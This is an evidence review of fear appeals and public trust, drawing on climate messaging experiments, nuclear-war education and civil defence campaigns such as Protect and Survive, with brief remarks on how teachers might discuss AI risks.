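*Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) reports two experiments based on the observation that many people like to believe the world is just, orderly and stable. News that climate change will ruin the lives of innocent people contradicts this belief, and one way to protect the belief is to doubt the news. In the first experiment, 97 Berkeley students answered questions about how just they thought the world was, then read an article on global warming. The article ended with warnings of disaster for half of them and with possible solutions for the others. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, those who read the warnings became more sceptical about global warming, and those who read the solutions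 became less sceptical.

Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second experiment, for which the researchers recruited 45 people online. To briefly strengthen or weaken participants' belief in a just world, they had half of them unscramble sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" and the rest unscramble sentences with the opposite message. After a frightening video about climate change, the people who had unscrambled the sentences about justice prevailing were more sceptical than the others.

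In the first experiment, both groups read about a serious problem, but only one group read about a solution. The message backfired only when it left out the solution, and only among people with a particular worldview. This is a more specific finding than the claim people often cite this work to prove, that frightening messages backfire.

The sample is also very small. With 97 students split into two groups, the margin of error on a simple difference between the groups is about ±0.4 standard deviations. The margin is about twice as wide for the claim here, that the effect of the ending differs between two kinds of student. Feinberg and Willer came to share this concern. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) described the original studies as too small to measure the effect reliably and proposed repeating them with 6,860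 people, 48 times as many as before.

Single experiments that support using fear have been no more dependable. In 2018 Chris Skurka and colleagues reported that a threatening message about climate change made young adults see more risk and feel more ready to become activists. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*. The main effects did not reappear, according to *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications.

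### The 63-country trial

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 participants in 63 countries to one of eleven messages or exercises, or to a comparison group that read a passage of literature. One of the messages was a deliberately gloomy account of the effects of climate change. Afterwards, participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they completed, up to eight, the researchers paid for a tree to be planted.

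Of the eleven messages, the gloomy one increased people's willingness to share the most, by 12.1% (the likely range is 9.8% to 14.6%). It also reduced the number of trees that people planted. In an article on the website Resilience, members of the team took this as a sign that doom leads people to post alarming things but see no point in making an effort.

That may be right, but there are two reasons to doubt it. Three messages that were not gloomy also reduced tree planting. One of them asked people to write a letter to a child about what they were doing to keep the planet habitable, and it raised support for climate policy more than any other message (by 2.6 points on a scale of 100). The messages that reduced planting also took longest to complete, and people who have spent longer on a survey have less patience left for a dull task at the end. When the team adjusted for time spent, five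 of the messages increased planting. Some of the negative effects remained, so fatigue may not be the whole explanation, but the drop in planting is weak evidence that fear in particular stops people from acting.

The trial's policy results are stronger evidence of backfire. Among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate, up to about 65 on a scale of 100, the gloomy message reduced support for climate policies. The average participant started at about 86, so this hardly affects the overall result, but a campaigner may care most about these doubters. As in Feinberg's results, the frightening message repelled only part of the audience. But it also made many doubters more willing to share the climate fact, so a campaigner who counted only shares would have thought the message worked on people whose support for the policies it had reduced.

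### *The Day After*

The television film *The Day After* was probably the largest single effort to frighten adults about a technology. It dramatised a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and the slow deaths of the survivors. More than 80 million Americans watched it when ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. Many commentators expected it to turn the public against the arms race, and supporters of President Reagan's defence policy feared that it would.

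*Before and after the day after: The unexpected results of a televised drama* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes a telephone survey of random samples of Americans across the country on the evening of the broadcast. Some were interviewed before the film and others after it. The survey did not find the large shift in attitudes that had been expected, but it could detect only immediate changes. After the film, ABC also showed Secretary of State George Shultz defending the government's policy, so some viewers had heard a response to the film before they were interviewed.

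In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) disputed the impression that press reports of the polls had given. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Unlike the polls, they asked how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether people thought their own political actions could help to prevent one. A film can change these thoughts and beliefs without changing anyone's opinion of a missile programme, and the belief that one's actions can help, a form of efficacy, would be especially important in Witte's model. They called the design quasi-experimental, acknowledging the weakness that people chose for themselves whether to watch. Viewers may have differed from non-viewers, and the advance publicity was so heavy that it could have influenced both groups.

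Steyaert (1985) applied much the same reasoning to the film before Witte published her model. He argued that the film would frighten viewers without offering them a clear way to remove the threat, and so weaken their intention to work to stop nuclear war. He questioned 63 undergraduates before and after the broadcast, too few to distinguish any but a very large effect from chance.

Existing opinion may also explain why such a frightening film changed opinion so little. Surveys from the period suggest that most Americans thought nuclear war fairly unlikely but expected it to bring total destruction and kill them, so the film could hardly make them expect anything worse. In a master's thesis on the nuclear fears of the 1980s, Powell shows that Americans' expectations of war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film appeared and about a third of the country watched it.

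### When nobody can carry out the remedy alone

Witte's two questions about the remedy are easy to answer for a seat belt but much harder for an arms treaty. Suppose a reader thinks that a campaign of a million people would have a 40% chance of winning a treaty, and that the treaty would have a 50% chance of preventing a war that would otherwise happen. The campaign would then have a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) of preventing the war. Divided equally among the members, that is a one in five million chance each. The reader can easily sign a petition, so her self-efficacy is high, but her signature by itself achieves almost nothing.

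People do join campaigns against collective dangers, so many must be judging political remedies by what the group can achieve and not by what their own contribution will add. If everyone looked only at their own contribution, every warning about a collective danger would push its readers into fear control, and nobody would join. Psychologists call the belief that a group can succeed collective efficacy. *Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change*, by Ferrara, Roberto and Witte, describes how researchers have extended the model to include collective efficacy and threats to a whole community. It also discusses audiences who are very frightened before the message arrives. By the logic of the score, more fear is useless for them and only a better remedy can help.

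A teacher can raise collective efficacy by showing that collective action has worked before. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested seventeen climate messages on 31,324 Americans, with a comparison group that watched a video about tying knots. The most consistently effective message described successful campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's push for the American climate law of 2022, and told readers that taking part would make them happier and bring them closer to other people. It raised public advocacy by 10 percentage points, or 0.30 standard deviations, on a combined measure that included signing up for newsletters and promising to attend a march. Political advocacy rose by 6 points.

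One of the other messages paired frightening predictions about storms, drought and heat with possible solutions, much as Witte would recommend, but it did less well than the successful message. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fear, because the frightening message also dwelt on injustice to the poor and the researchers did not try adding the threat to the successful message. Follow-up experiments did show that success stories and the promise of good feelings worked better together than either did alone.

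Much of the improvement was in what participants promised to do. One of the few real actions was writing a letter, which the researchers then delivered to the participant's representative. A different message had the largest effect on letter writing. It presented protecting the environment as patriotic and raised the odds of writing by 27%, which takes the share of people who wrote from 41% to about 47%. There is also no evidence that any of the effects lasted. Only a quarter of the participants answered a second survey two weeks later. The groups no longer differed, but there were too few people to detect a modest effect.

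Other evidence suggests that telling people the remedy works matters more than telling them they can carry it out. When researchers pooled studies of behaviour alone, frightening messages had a stronger effect if they included evidence that the recommended action brings good results. Assuring people that they could carry it out made no difference. Such evidence is harder to provide for collective dangers, because it has to be about governments and other people. Campaigners often resort to recommending small personal steps that everyone can manage, such as eating less meat. But Goldwert and colleagues cite research in which presenting climate change as a matter of individual choices made people feel helpless and worry that others would not do their share.

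Individuals can protect themselves against some of the dangers in warnings about AI, but not others. Someone who hears about voice-cloning fraud can agree on a password with her family that evening, so a frightening story about it comes with a simple remedy. She has no such remedy if she hears that developers may lose control of a powerful system. That would take a law, a treaty or pressure on a company, and to believe in it she needs to know who is trying to bring it about and whether anything similar has worked before. Children can do even less, because they cannot vote. A teacher of adults can use past arms control agreements as real examples, but also has to explain how far AI resembles the weapons those agreements covered.

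## What nuclear drills and nuclear war lessons did to schoolchildren

Children can't avoid a frightening lesson as easily as adults can put down a frightening leaflet. They also don't vote or buy much, so frightening them changes laws and markets slowly, while any distress begins at once. American schools taught two generations of children about nuclear war. In the 1950s teachers had pupils practise a physical drill, and in the 1980s they more often talked about feelings, treaties and letters to politicians. Researchers measured very little of the effects of either approach.

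### *Duck and Cover*

In 1951, two years after the first Soviet atomic test, the Federal Civil Defense Administration hired Archer Productions, a New York advertising firm, to teach children what to do in an atomic attack. *Duck and Cover* came out as a film, a radio programme, a record and a pamphlet. The Oregon History Project's *Duck and Cover, Civil Defense Pamphlet* puts the number of pamphlets at 20 million. Schools began showing the film in March 1952, with the endorsement of the National Education Association, the largest American teachers' organisation.

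The film's hero is Bert, a cartoon turtle who drops to the ground and retreats into his shell after an explosion. Pupils practised getting under a desk or against a wall and covering their faces and the backs of their necks. Pruitt (2019), in *How ‘Duck-and-Cover’ Drills Channeled America’s Cold War Anxiety*, says the film treats the bomb as one more danger a child can learn to handle, like fire, car accidents or sunburn. Some teachers softened the drills further. Teachers in Detroit sang songs and played records in the refuge area, and a teacher in Newton, Massachusetts, decorated the school's bomb shelter as a reading den.

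The teaching was only partly reassuring. *We Must Be Ready* (Tran, 2019) examined the film together with guidelines for elementary schools from the federal agency, North Carolina and Michigan. These materials made the bomb seem like an ordinary hazard and taught children to obey adults and rely on themselves, but also presented a nuclear attack as unavoidable.

Officials wanted people alarmed enough to join civil defence programmes but not so alarmed that they panicked or gave up. They also wanted to reach parents. Children repeat at home nearly everything they learn, and Gregory (2019), in *Civil Defense is YOUR Job!*, writes that officials saw this as a "sly means" of educating adults.

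The advice to take cover under desks was better than its reputation. According to Mental Floss, it was meant to protect children from flying debris, and many postwar schools had floor-to-ceiling windows that became known as "walls of death". The historian Alex Wellerstein told Pruitt that a desk was useless against a bomb directly overhead but could help against one that exploded a little way off. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had few bombs, and they were similar to those the United States had dropped on Japan.

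Hydrogen bombs could do blast damage much farther away than earlier atomic bombs. A bomb a thousand times as powerful does the same blast damage about ten times as far away. A school three miles from the target might have lost its windows to an earlier bomb, but a large hydrogen bomb would have flattened it. By 1957 the civil defence agency's annual statistical report listed the film *Duck and Cover* as obsolete (Library of Congress, 2015).

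Historians disagree about how far Washington imposed all this on schools. JoAnne Brown's influential 1988 article concluded that teachers and administrators had themselves wanted to bring the bomb into the classroom. In a passage quoted in a University of Northern Iowa library guide, she adds that civil defence let them claim a share of a federal budget that was going increasingly to defence. Preston, in *A golden age of security and education?*, agrees that civil defence greatly influenced schools, but warns that Brown and others underplay the resistance. They relied heavily, he notes, on the records of groups that favoured civil defence and of the civil defence agency itself, which advertised its successes and played down its failures.

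The evidence of how the drills affected children comes mainly from memory. Wellerstein reports that people who talk about the drills today recall being terrified by them, but people with dull memories of a drill have less reason to talk about it. Another historian, Dee Garrison, has argued that pupils' reactions later fuelled the movements against war and nuclear weapons, among both pupils and outraged parents. If she is right, the drills backfired on their sponsor. The same children also lived through the Berlin and Cuban crises, and nobody followed pupils who practised the drills alongside similar pupils who did not, so it is impossible to say how much of their fear came from the drills rather than the threat of nuclear war.

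### Surveys of children's nuclear fears

Researchers began asking children about nuclear war during those crises. *Nuclear Issues and Student Anxiety* (Schell, 1986), a master's thesis from Simon Fraser University in Canada, reviews what they found. Milton Schwebel asked more than 3,000 students, from eight-year-olds to first-year undergraduates, whether there was going to be a war, whether they cared, and what they thought of fallout shelters. Almost half expected a war in their lifetime. Sibylle Escalona asked 311 children aged 10 to 17 how the world might be different in ten years. She deliberately did not mention war, but 70% brought up war or peace themselves.

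Researchers then largely dropped the subject until the late 1970s, when the psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack surveyed 1,151 pupils for a task force of the American Psychiatric Association. More than half thought a nuclear war was likely in their lifetime, and 70% thought the United States would not survive it. More than half also said nuclear developments had affected their plans for marriage, children or other parts of their future. Beardslee and Mack published these results in 1982, and teachers who wanted nuclear lessons in schools often quoted such figures.

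Critics objected that many questionnaires asked only about nuclear matters, which could make children more afraid and prompt alarming answers. They also said that most American samples came from northeastern cities or California, and that researchers had not chosen them to represent the country. They added that few surveys asked about other fears, so most could not show whether a child worried more about missiles than about exams.

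John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor asked 913 students aged about 12 to 18 about their worries in three ways. When the students wrote down their three greatest worries, only 9% mentioned war or nuclear war. When they rated a list of 20 worries, nuclear war came third, behind a parent's death and bad grades. When they picked their five greatest worries from the list, it came second. The same students appeared almost indifferent to nuclear war before they saw the list and very worried afterwards. A researcher who wants to know whether pupils fear AI should likewise ask for their worries first and mention AI only later.

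The questions alone do not explain the fear, however. In Toronto, about half of 1,011 pupils named war among their three greatest fears without seeing a list. In Finland, 79% of 12-year-olds did so, but only 48% of 18-year-olds. The best evidence of change over time comes from Monitoring the Future, a large American survey of school leavers that uses the same questions every year. The share who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7% in 1975 to 31% in 1982. The wording cannot explain that rise, and neither can the nuclear courses of the 1980s, most of which had not yet begun.

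It is much less certain whether the fear did children lasting harm. Escalona and Schwebel argued that young people who doubted they had a future would not learn to plan or to wait for rewards, but neither could compare those young people with a generation that had grown up without the bomb. Robert Coles, another psychiatrist, objected that a child who says he is afraid of nuclear war may not behave any differently because of it. Fear of nuclear war also overlaps with general anxiety. Schell's university students who were more anxious in general tended to report being afraid of nuclear war more often, although the correlation was modest (0.25).

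### Nuclear war lessons in the 1980s

In April 1982 an organisation called Ground Zero ran a week of events about nuclear war and offered schools a slide show and a short course. Education Week's *National News Roundup* (1982) reports that about 1,200 high schools took part, a figure Ground Zero estimated from requests for information. At St. Albans, a private school in Washington, pupils aged about nine and up watched two films. The chaplain said that some of the older pupils came away alarmed about nuclear war and others more concerned about keeping America's military strong, while the younger ones did not know what to think.

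Longer courses followed, including *Choices*, a unit on conflict and nuclear war for pupils of about 12 to 14 that the National Education Association helped to produce, and *Decision Making in a Nuclear Age*, a course for high schools. Educators for Social Responsibility, a new teachers' group, encouraged schools to teach about nuclear war. Its president, Tony Wagner, had asked a fourth-grader, aged nine or ten, why they should. The boy answered, "So that when we all get blown away, we'll know why."

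Even so, Wagner opposed teaching young children about the weapons. In the Los Angeles Times' *Controversy Over Nuclear Age Education*, he suggested that they learn to settle quarrels and negotiate, and that teachers wait until they were 12 or 13 to teach them about megatons. His group also warned parents that *The Day After* was unsuitable for children under 12. *Educators Issue ‘Parent Advisory’ On Post-Nuclear-War TV Program* (Currence, 1983) reports that the National Education Association, which supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, issued its first parent advisory about a television programme. So advocates of teaching children about nuclear war also worried about frightening them.

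Some teachers dealt with the fear directly. Horton's *Facing Nuclear Facts--and Fears--in the Classroom* describes a session with pupils of about 12 to 14 that therapists and educators filmed for the Los Angeles school district. When asked what the words "Nuclear Age" brought to mind, the pupils pictured mushroom clouds, darkness and starvation, and one girl compared herself to a puppet. The method was to have pupils share and accept these feelings, learn the facts, form opinions, and then act. Lynn Greenberg, the psychotherapist who directed the group behind the session, believed that taking action makes people feel less helpless.

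In Burnaby, near Vancouver, pupils of about 11 to 13 had ten 40-minute lessons over five weeks. The lessons first covered quarrels among the pupils and ways of handling anger, then how hatred affects behaviour and what the pupils thought of the Soviet Union. In the sixth lesson they watched a video of Soviet children talking about nuclear war and compared the children's opinions with their own. Two lessons on nuclear war covered facts about the weapons and gave pupils time to voice their feelings. After a lesson on Martin Luther King as a peacemaker, the pupils listed things they could do for peace, put them in order and planned the first steps together.

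Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative campaigner, told the Los Angeles Times that nuclear war lessons were designed to fill children with "fear and guilt and despair". Her charge about the teachers' motives was political, but researchers could measure whether the lessons frightened children.

### What changed in Burnaby

The causal evidence is very thin for teaching that reached so many schools. Schell's evaluation of the Burnaby course is the most informative study with a comparison group. She matched the classes that took the course with others of similar size, age and social background, and gave both groups the same questionnaires in October and December. The teachers had volunteered, so classes were not randomly assigned to the course. Three schools withdrew because parents objected, so the study probably missed children from the families most hostile to the course.

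The course made pupils feel more able to help prevent nuclear war. Both groups began with the same average score for this, and by December the taught pupils were about 0.7 standard deviations ahead. Schell could use complete answers from only 138 of the 305 pupils who began, so that figure has a margin of error of at least ±0.3. Some of the gap came from a fall in the comparison group's score. The taught pupils also did better on a quiz about the course, but the quiz is a poor measure of their knowledge of nuclear weapons because it included questions such as what Martin Luther King was famous for.

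Schell had expected the lessons to reduce anxiety. Instead, the taught pupils scored slightly higher in December on a standard test of how anxious they felt at that moment, while the comparison group scored slightly lower. The difference was statistically significant, but she considered it too small to matter clinically, and both groups stayed within the normal range. Her simpler questions show larger differences:

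| Share of pupils | Taught: October | Taught: December | Comparison: October | Comparison: December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fear or worry about nuclear war in the past month | 36% | 25% | 31% | 58% |
| Fear or worry at least weekly (by subtraction) | 26% | 26% | 21% | 10% |
| War among their three greatest fears | 63% | 81% | 57% | 59% |
| Peace among their three greatest hopes | 44% | 60% | 31% | 24% |
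| Talked about nuclear war at least weekly | 11% | 35% | 6% | 5% |

Schell described the rise in fear as marginal, which is fair if one looks only at the pupils who took the lessons. The share of them who were afraid every week did not change. But in the comparison group, that share fell by half and the share with no fear nearly doubled. Something seems to have calmed the comparison group that autumn, possibly the first summit between Reagan and Gorbachev in November 1985, and the lessons may have kept the taught pupils from calming down too.

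There are reasons to be cautious about the table. More pupils answered these questions than entered the main analysis, but many still dropped out between October and December. Children who get a questionnaire from the teacher who has just given them ten lessons on conflict and war may well write "war" because they think it is the expected answer. The teachers thought their pupils had become less anxious because the children now felt they could do something. The questionnaires support the teachers' view that pupils felt more in control, but not that they were less anxious.

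Schell also studied a 13-week university course on the psychology of nuclear war. The share of students who felt fear or anxiety about nuclear war at least weekly rose from 8% to 53%, while in the comparison class it fell from 5% to zero. But 80 students on the course answered at the start and only 32 at the end, so the rise may partly reflect who answered. In her main analysis, which used complete answers from 19 students on the course and nine in the comparison class, she found no effect on anxiety, knowledge or the sense of control. She noted that this course gave students information without teaching them how to bring about change. That fits Witte's idea that people need a remedy as well as a threat, but the two courses also differed in length, content and the age of the students.

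Other evaluations found even less. In a small thesis from Oregon, Albert found largely no difference between students who had taken nuclear lessons and those who had not. David London ran a one-day workshop for 72 high school students in response to *The Day After*, with no comparison group. On average, the students knew more facts by the end, but their anxiety and attitudes did not change significantly. Those who did become more anxious tended to have learned more, felt more affected by the subject, and had families who were more concerned about nuclear war. London thought some anxiety might be necessary for learning, but the finding could equally mean that the same lesson is harder on some children than on others.

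### Climate anxiety and the effect of taking action

Surveys of young people's feelings about climate change resemble the nuclear surveys. In a 2021 survey by Caroline Hickman and colleagues of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Eric Lewandowski and colleagues reported similar figures, 58% and 38%, in a 2024 study of nearly 16,000 Americans of the same age.

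These samples are far larger than those of the 1980s and cover more places. But the questionnaires were about climate change, and Hickman's included statements as strong as "humanity is doomed" for people to agree or disagree with. Goldenring and Doctor's experience suggests that fewer would have named climate change if simply asked what worried them. Neither team compared young people who had been through climate lessons with those who had not. Lewandowski and colleagues found more distress among people who reported more kinds of severe weather where they lived, which suggests that some of the distress came from something other than lessons.

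Many teachers now share Greenberg's belief that doing something about a danger relieves the distress. The nuclear surveys only partly support this belief. In Burnaby, before any lessons, pupils who felt more able to help prevent nuclear war also tended to be more frightened (a correlation of 0.33). In a second Toronto survey, of 1,020 pupils, those who felt afraid every day were more likely to have taken some action against nuclear war. They may have acted because they were afraid, but acting had evidently not removed the fear.

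Climate researchers have found a more encouraging pattern. In 2022 Sarah Schwartz and colleagues reported on a survey of 284 American students aged 18 to 35. Those with more climate anxiety tended to have more symptoms of depression, but the link was weaker among those who took part in collective action, such as campaigning. It was no weaker among those who took private steps such as recycling. Collective action may protect people against depression, or depressed people may be less likely to take part, and a single survey cannot show which. Carlie Trott studied an after-school programme in which 55 American children aged 10 to 12 learned about climate change and then planned local projects. The children said they felt more able to act, but the study had no comparison group.

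To find out whether action helps, researchers would have to randomly assign some classes to learn only the facts and others to learn the same facts and carry out a project, then ask both groups about their worries several months later. None of these studies did that. The Burnaby findings give a teacher some reason to expect that helping 12-year-olds write to a politician at the end of an AI lesson will make them feel more capable, but there is no good evidence yet that it will make them less afraid.

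## Trust in the speaker: official reassurance and lessons paid for by industry

The Burnaby pupils could not check what their teachers told them about nuclear weapons. Most adults are in the same position when an engineer talks about a reactor or a minister talks about fallout. They can't judge the claim, so they judge whether the speaker knows the subject and whether he has a reason to mislead them. Psychologists call trust in a speaker's knowledge competence-based and trust in his motives benevolence-based.

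Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss of Yale University showed in 1951 that an article can be more persuasive when readers trust its source. They gave students articles on four disputed questions, one of which was whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. Some students read that the submarine article was by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and others that it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Both groups learned the facts equally well, but across the four topics about three times as many students were persuaded when the source was trustworthy. A month later the difference had disappeared. The students seemed to remember the argument but no longer connected it with its author.

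In 2000, Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich asked 90 students about 25 hazards and found that those who trusted the authorities saw less risk, but only in hazards they felt they knew little about. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards, and their results contradicted this finding. When they explored the data further, trust seemed to matter more where people felt they had too little personal control. They had not planned this analysis in detail, so it needs testing again. If it is right, people who learn how a reactor or an AI system works will still care whether they can trust whoever runs it, because they still depend on that person.

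Most of this evidence comes from surveys, which reveal little about cause, as Siegrist (2021) warns in *Trust and Risk Perception*. Trust may make people less worried about a technology, or people who like the technology may be more willing to trust those who manage it.

### Is trust lost faster than it is gained?

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Slovic argued that conflicts over technology come more from distrust than from public ignorance. He asked 103 students to imagine living near a large nuclear power station and to rate how much each of 45 possible news items would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news affected trust much more than good news did, which Slovic called the asymmetry principle because trust is easier to destroy than to create. The only good news that raised trust much was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with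 the legal power to shut the plant down.

He gave several reasons for it. Accidents are distinct events that make the news, while days without accidents go unreported. People also find bad news more believable than good news, and those who distrust a company tend to avoid contact with it, so they miss evidence that might change their minds.

The asymmetry need not be irrational. Suppose an honest operator has a 1% chance in any year of being caught hiding an accident, and a dishonest one has a 20% chance. A resident who has no idea which kind she lives next to starts with even odds and updates them like this:

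new odds of honesty = old odds × (chance of the event if honest ÷ chance if dishonest)

If the newspapers reveal a cover-up, she multiplies the odds that the operator is honest by 1/20, which lowers the probability from 50% to about 5%. After a year without a scandal, she multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. At that rate, she needs about 14 years without a scandal to get back to 50%.

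Later researchers found that the effect of news also depends on what people already thought. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys about the nuclear power and food industries. People who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. In the nuclear survey, they also rated the good news as less positive.

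This raises a problem for Slovic's result. If most of an audience already dislikes a technology, bad news will have more effect on average simply because it fits what most people believe. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tested this with 396 people in Britain, where most people opposed genetically modified food. People with clear views for or against it interpreted events to suit those views, which explained most of the extra effect of bad news. But bad news still had more effect than good news on people without clear views. So an official facing a hostile audience gains little from good news, as the Austrian government found when it campaigned for nuclear power in the 1970s. An official facing an undecided audience can still lose a lot of trust through a single mistake.

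People may also react more strongly to being let down themselves than to reading about it. Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, had 286 Chinese students play a game for money. A player could take a safe 10 yuan or rely on a partner, who would either split 30 yuan equally or keep 22 of it. Players who learned that their partner had been greedy became less willing to rely on a partner again, and their willingness fell more than it rose among players with a fair partner. When other students only received descriptive information, good and bad news had about equal effects. The first experiment had only about 35 players per group, and its result was of borderline statistical significance. Players were also dealing with supposed strangers, played by a computer, so the game only loosely resembles the relationship between a public and its government.

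### *Protect and Survive*

The British government's civil defence campaign of 1980 is the best-documented case of an official message that failed because people distrusted its source. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of civil defence, began planning it in autumn 1975. *Protect and Survive – Creating the Campaign*, a history based on Home Office papers, shows that officials planned to give most of the information through radio and 20 short television films, with a booklet in support. Broadcasters would show the basic films weeks or months before an expected attack, and hold back the ones about sanitation and burials until war looked likelier. The booklet would come out late in the crisis, because readers needed to see it alongside the films and because officials "did not want to alarm the public". Printing and delivering it to every home would also have cost about £1 million, nearly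 ten times what the whole campaign had cost to make.

The planners tested the civil defence material in December 1975, in five places including Ealing and Sheffield. They chose council employees as participants to guarantee "a certain level of co-operation". The councils sympathised with the government's line on civil defence, though Sheffield's later declared the city a nuclear-free zone. Researchers asked participants what they remembered but did not require them to build a shelter. The test could show whether people understood the advice, but it left out most of those who would refuse to believe it.

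The booklet's first print run was about 2,000 copies, for council chiefs, emergency planners and the police. In early 1980, as relations between the superpowers worsened, newspapers took an interest in civil defence. According to *The Politics of the Unknown* (Laucht, 2018), someone leaked the booklet's contents to the media, and people speculated about what it said and whether it was secret. In May the government put it on sale.

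The Home Office's *Protect and Survive* (1980) told readers how to turn the most sheltered room of the house into a "fall-out room" and build an "inner refuge" in it. They could, for example, lean doors against an inner wall and pile bags of earth, books or clothing on top. They should stock food and three and a half gallons of drinking water per person for 14 days, and paint the windows a light colour to reflect the heat of the explosion. Anyone living near the top of a block of flats had to arrange to shelter lower down. If someone died, the family should put the body in another room, cover it and label it, then bury it if no instructions came over the radio within five days. Unless they had their own place or relatives to go to, people who moved away would get no help with food or housing from the council in their new area.

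Some of this was sound, since thick, heavy materials do block radiation, and the radiation from fallout drops to about a hundredth of its first-hour level within two days. The Home Office also admitted that a bomb would destroy everything within a certain distance. But the measures looked absurdly inadequate against the weapons. History Today's *How Not to Prepare for Nuclear War* (2020) compares the shelter to a den children build out of a sofa.

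Critics attacked both the government's competence and its motives. In *Civil Defence*, a pamphlet for the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), Bolsover (1982) cited press reports that Home Office planners expected an attack equal to about 13,000 Hiroshima bombs, and mocked the idea of sitting it out under a table. He compared the government to a ship's captain who whistles up a storm, pushes the crew overboard and throws them matchboxes to build rafts with. On motives, he quoted Leon Brittan, a minister who had told Parliament in February 1980 that Britain needed adequate civil defence if its nuclear deterrent was to be credible. To Bolsover, this showed that the booklet had more to do with preparing for war than with saving lives.

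In *Protest and Survive*, published the same spring, E. P. Thompson argued that protest was the only realistic form of civil defence, which gave frightened readers a remedy the official booklet did not mention. The Home Office had written its advice for people with a few days left and no other choice, but the public read it in peacetime, when they could still object to the weapons.

*If All Else Fails ... Survival* (Buscemi, 2020) describes how an alliance of scientists, doctors, artists, Labour politicians and local councils later used the booklet's doubtful credibility to attack Margaret Thatcher's government. *Protest and survive* (2018), a chapter on CND's campaign, examines how CND parodied official advice and publicity. Labour councils published their own accounts of what a nuclear attack would do, and in 1982 they forced the government to abandon a national civil defence exercise called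 Hard Rock. The government never released a successor to the booklet. Bad publicity is the usual explanation, but *The strange death of UK civil defence education in the 1980s* (2015) adds that the aims of the institutions involved were an obstacle.

People now remember the campaign as bigger than it was. The government never delivered the booklet to homes, but some people recall their terror when it came through the letterbox.

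### Did the booklet swell the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament?

CND grew enormously in these years. Hudson (2023), one of its vice-presidents, puts its national membership at 4,267 in 1979 and 90,000 in 1984. It is tempting to credit the government's own booklet, but a lot else happened at the same time:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1978–79 | CND's membership rises by 30% |
| 12 December 1979 | NATO decides to place American cruise and Pershing II missiles in western Europe |
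| 24 December 1979 | The Soviet Union invades Afghanistan |
| February 1980 | British newspapers and Parliament discuss civil defence |
| April 1980 | Over 40% of people in a British poll think nuclear war likely within ten years |
| May 1980 | *Protect and Survive* goes on sale |
| June–July 1980 | The government names the British cruise missile bases and decides to buy Trident missiles |
| 26 October 1980 | CND says 80,000 people attend its "Protest and Survive" rally in London |

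CND was therefore growing, and many people already expected a war, before the booklet went on sale. Morrison (1986), in *Cycles of Protest in the Post-War British Peace Movement*, thinks the booklet reassured no one and had the opposite of its intended effect. But she quotes two other writers who saw the missile decision as the catalyst that joined a small peace movement to wider public concern. The Independent also credits the missiles with CND's revival.

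A rough comparison with other countries suggests that the booklet was not the main cause, because protest was not much stronger in Britain than in countries that were expecting the missiles but had no such booklet. In autumn 1981 organisers counted about 250,000 demonstrators in London, 250,000 in Bonn and hundreds of thousands in Rome. (Organisers' figures run high; at a London rally the next year, the police counted half as many people as CND did.) The Netherlands and Belgium had reacted sooner. Bruce Kent, a leading figure in CND, wrote in *The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament is alive and well and gaining members* (1980) that the British response was still "well below" theirs.

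Kent's article is also the best evidence that civil defence publicity had some effect. He reported that inquiries at CND's office had risen steeply, and that the publicity had made many people realise that the aim was now to fight a nuclear war rather than deter one. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was writing at the time and could see the letters coming in. Laucht and Johnes (2018), in *Resist and Survive*, a study of protest in Wales, agree that Thompson's pamphlet did much to mobilise people. They also found that many protesters, such as the Swansea students who marched to the slogan "jobs not bombs", were angry about unemployment and Thatcher's government generally.

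The booklet clearly backfired on its sponsor by giving the movement a slogan, a target and an easy joke. But the missiles would probably have produced a mass movement anyway, and nobody knows how many of the new members joined because of the booklet.

### Lessons from an interested party

The Home Office put its name to its advice, but when a company or ministry supplies a lesson, pupils usually hear it from their own teacher, whom they have more reason to trust than the sponsor. AI companies now fund lessons as well as issuing warnings, so earlier sponsors' lessons are relevant. There is plenty of evidence about what those lessons contained, but hardly any about what pupils came to believe.

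Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech of 1953 began a campaign of exhibitions, films and publications in many countries. A chapter by critics of nuclear power in *Climate Change Denial and Public Relations* (Almiron and Xifra, 2020) describes the campaign as a public relations effort to clean up the image of atomic technology after Hiroshima. Electricity from the first full-scale American civilian plant cost ten times as much as ordinary electricity, and a vice-president of General Electric, which built reactors, admitted that nuclear power was expensive, contrary to what the public had been told.

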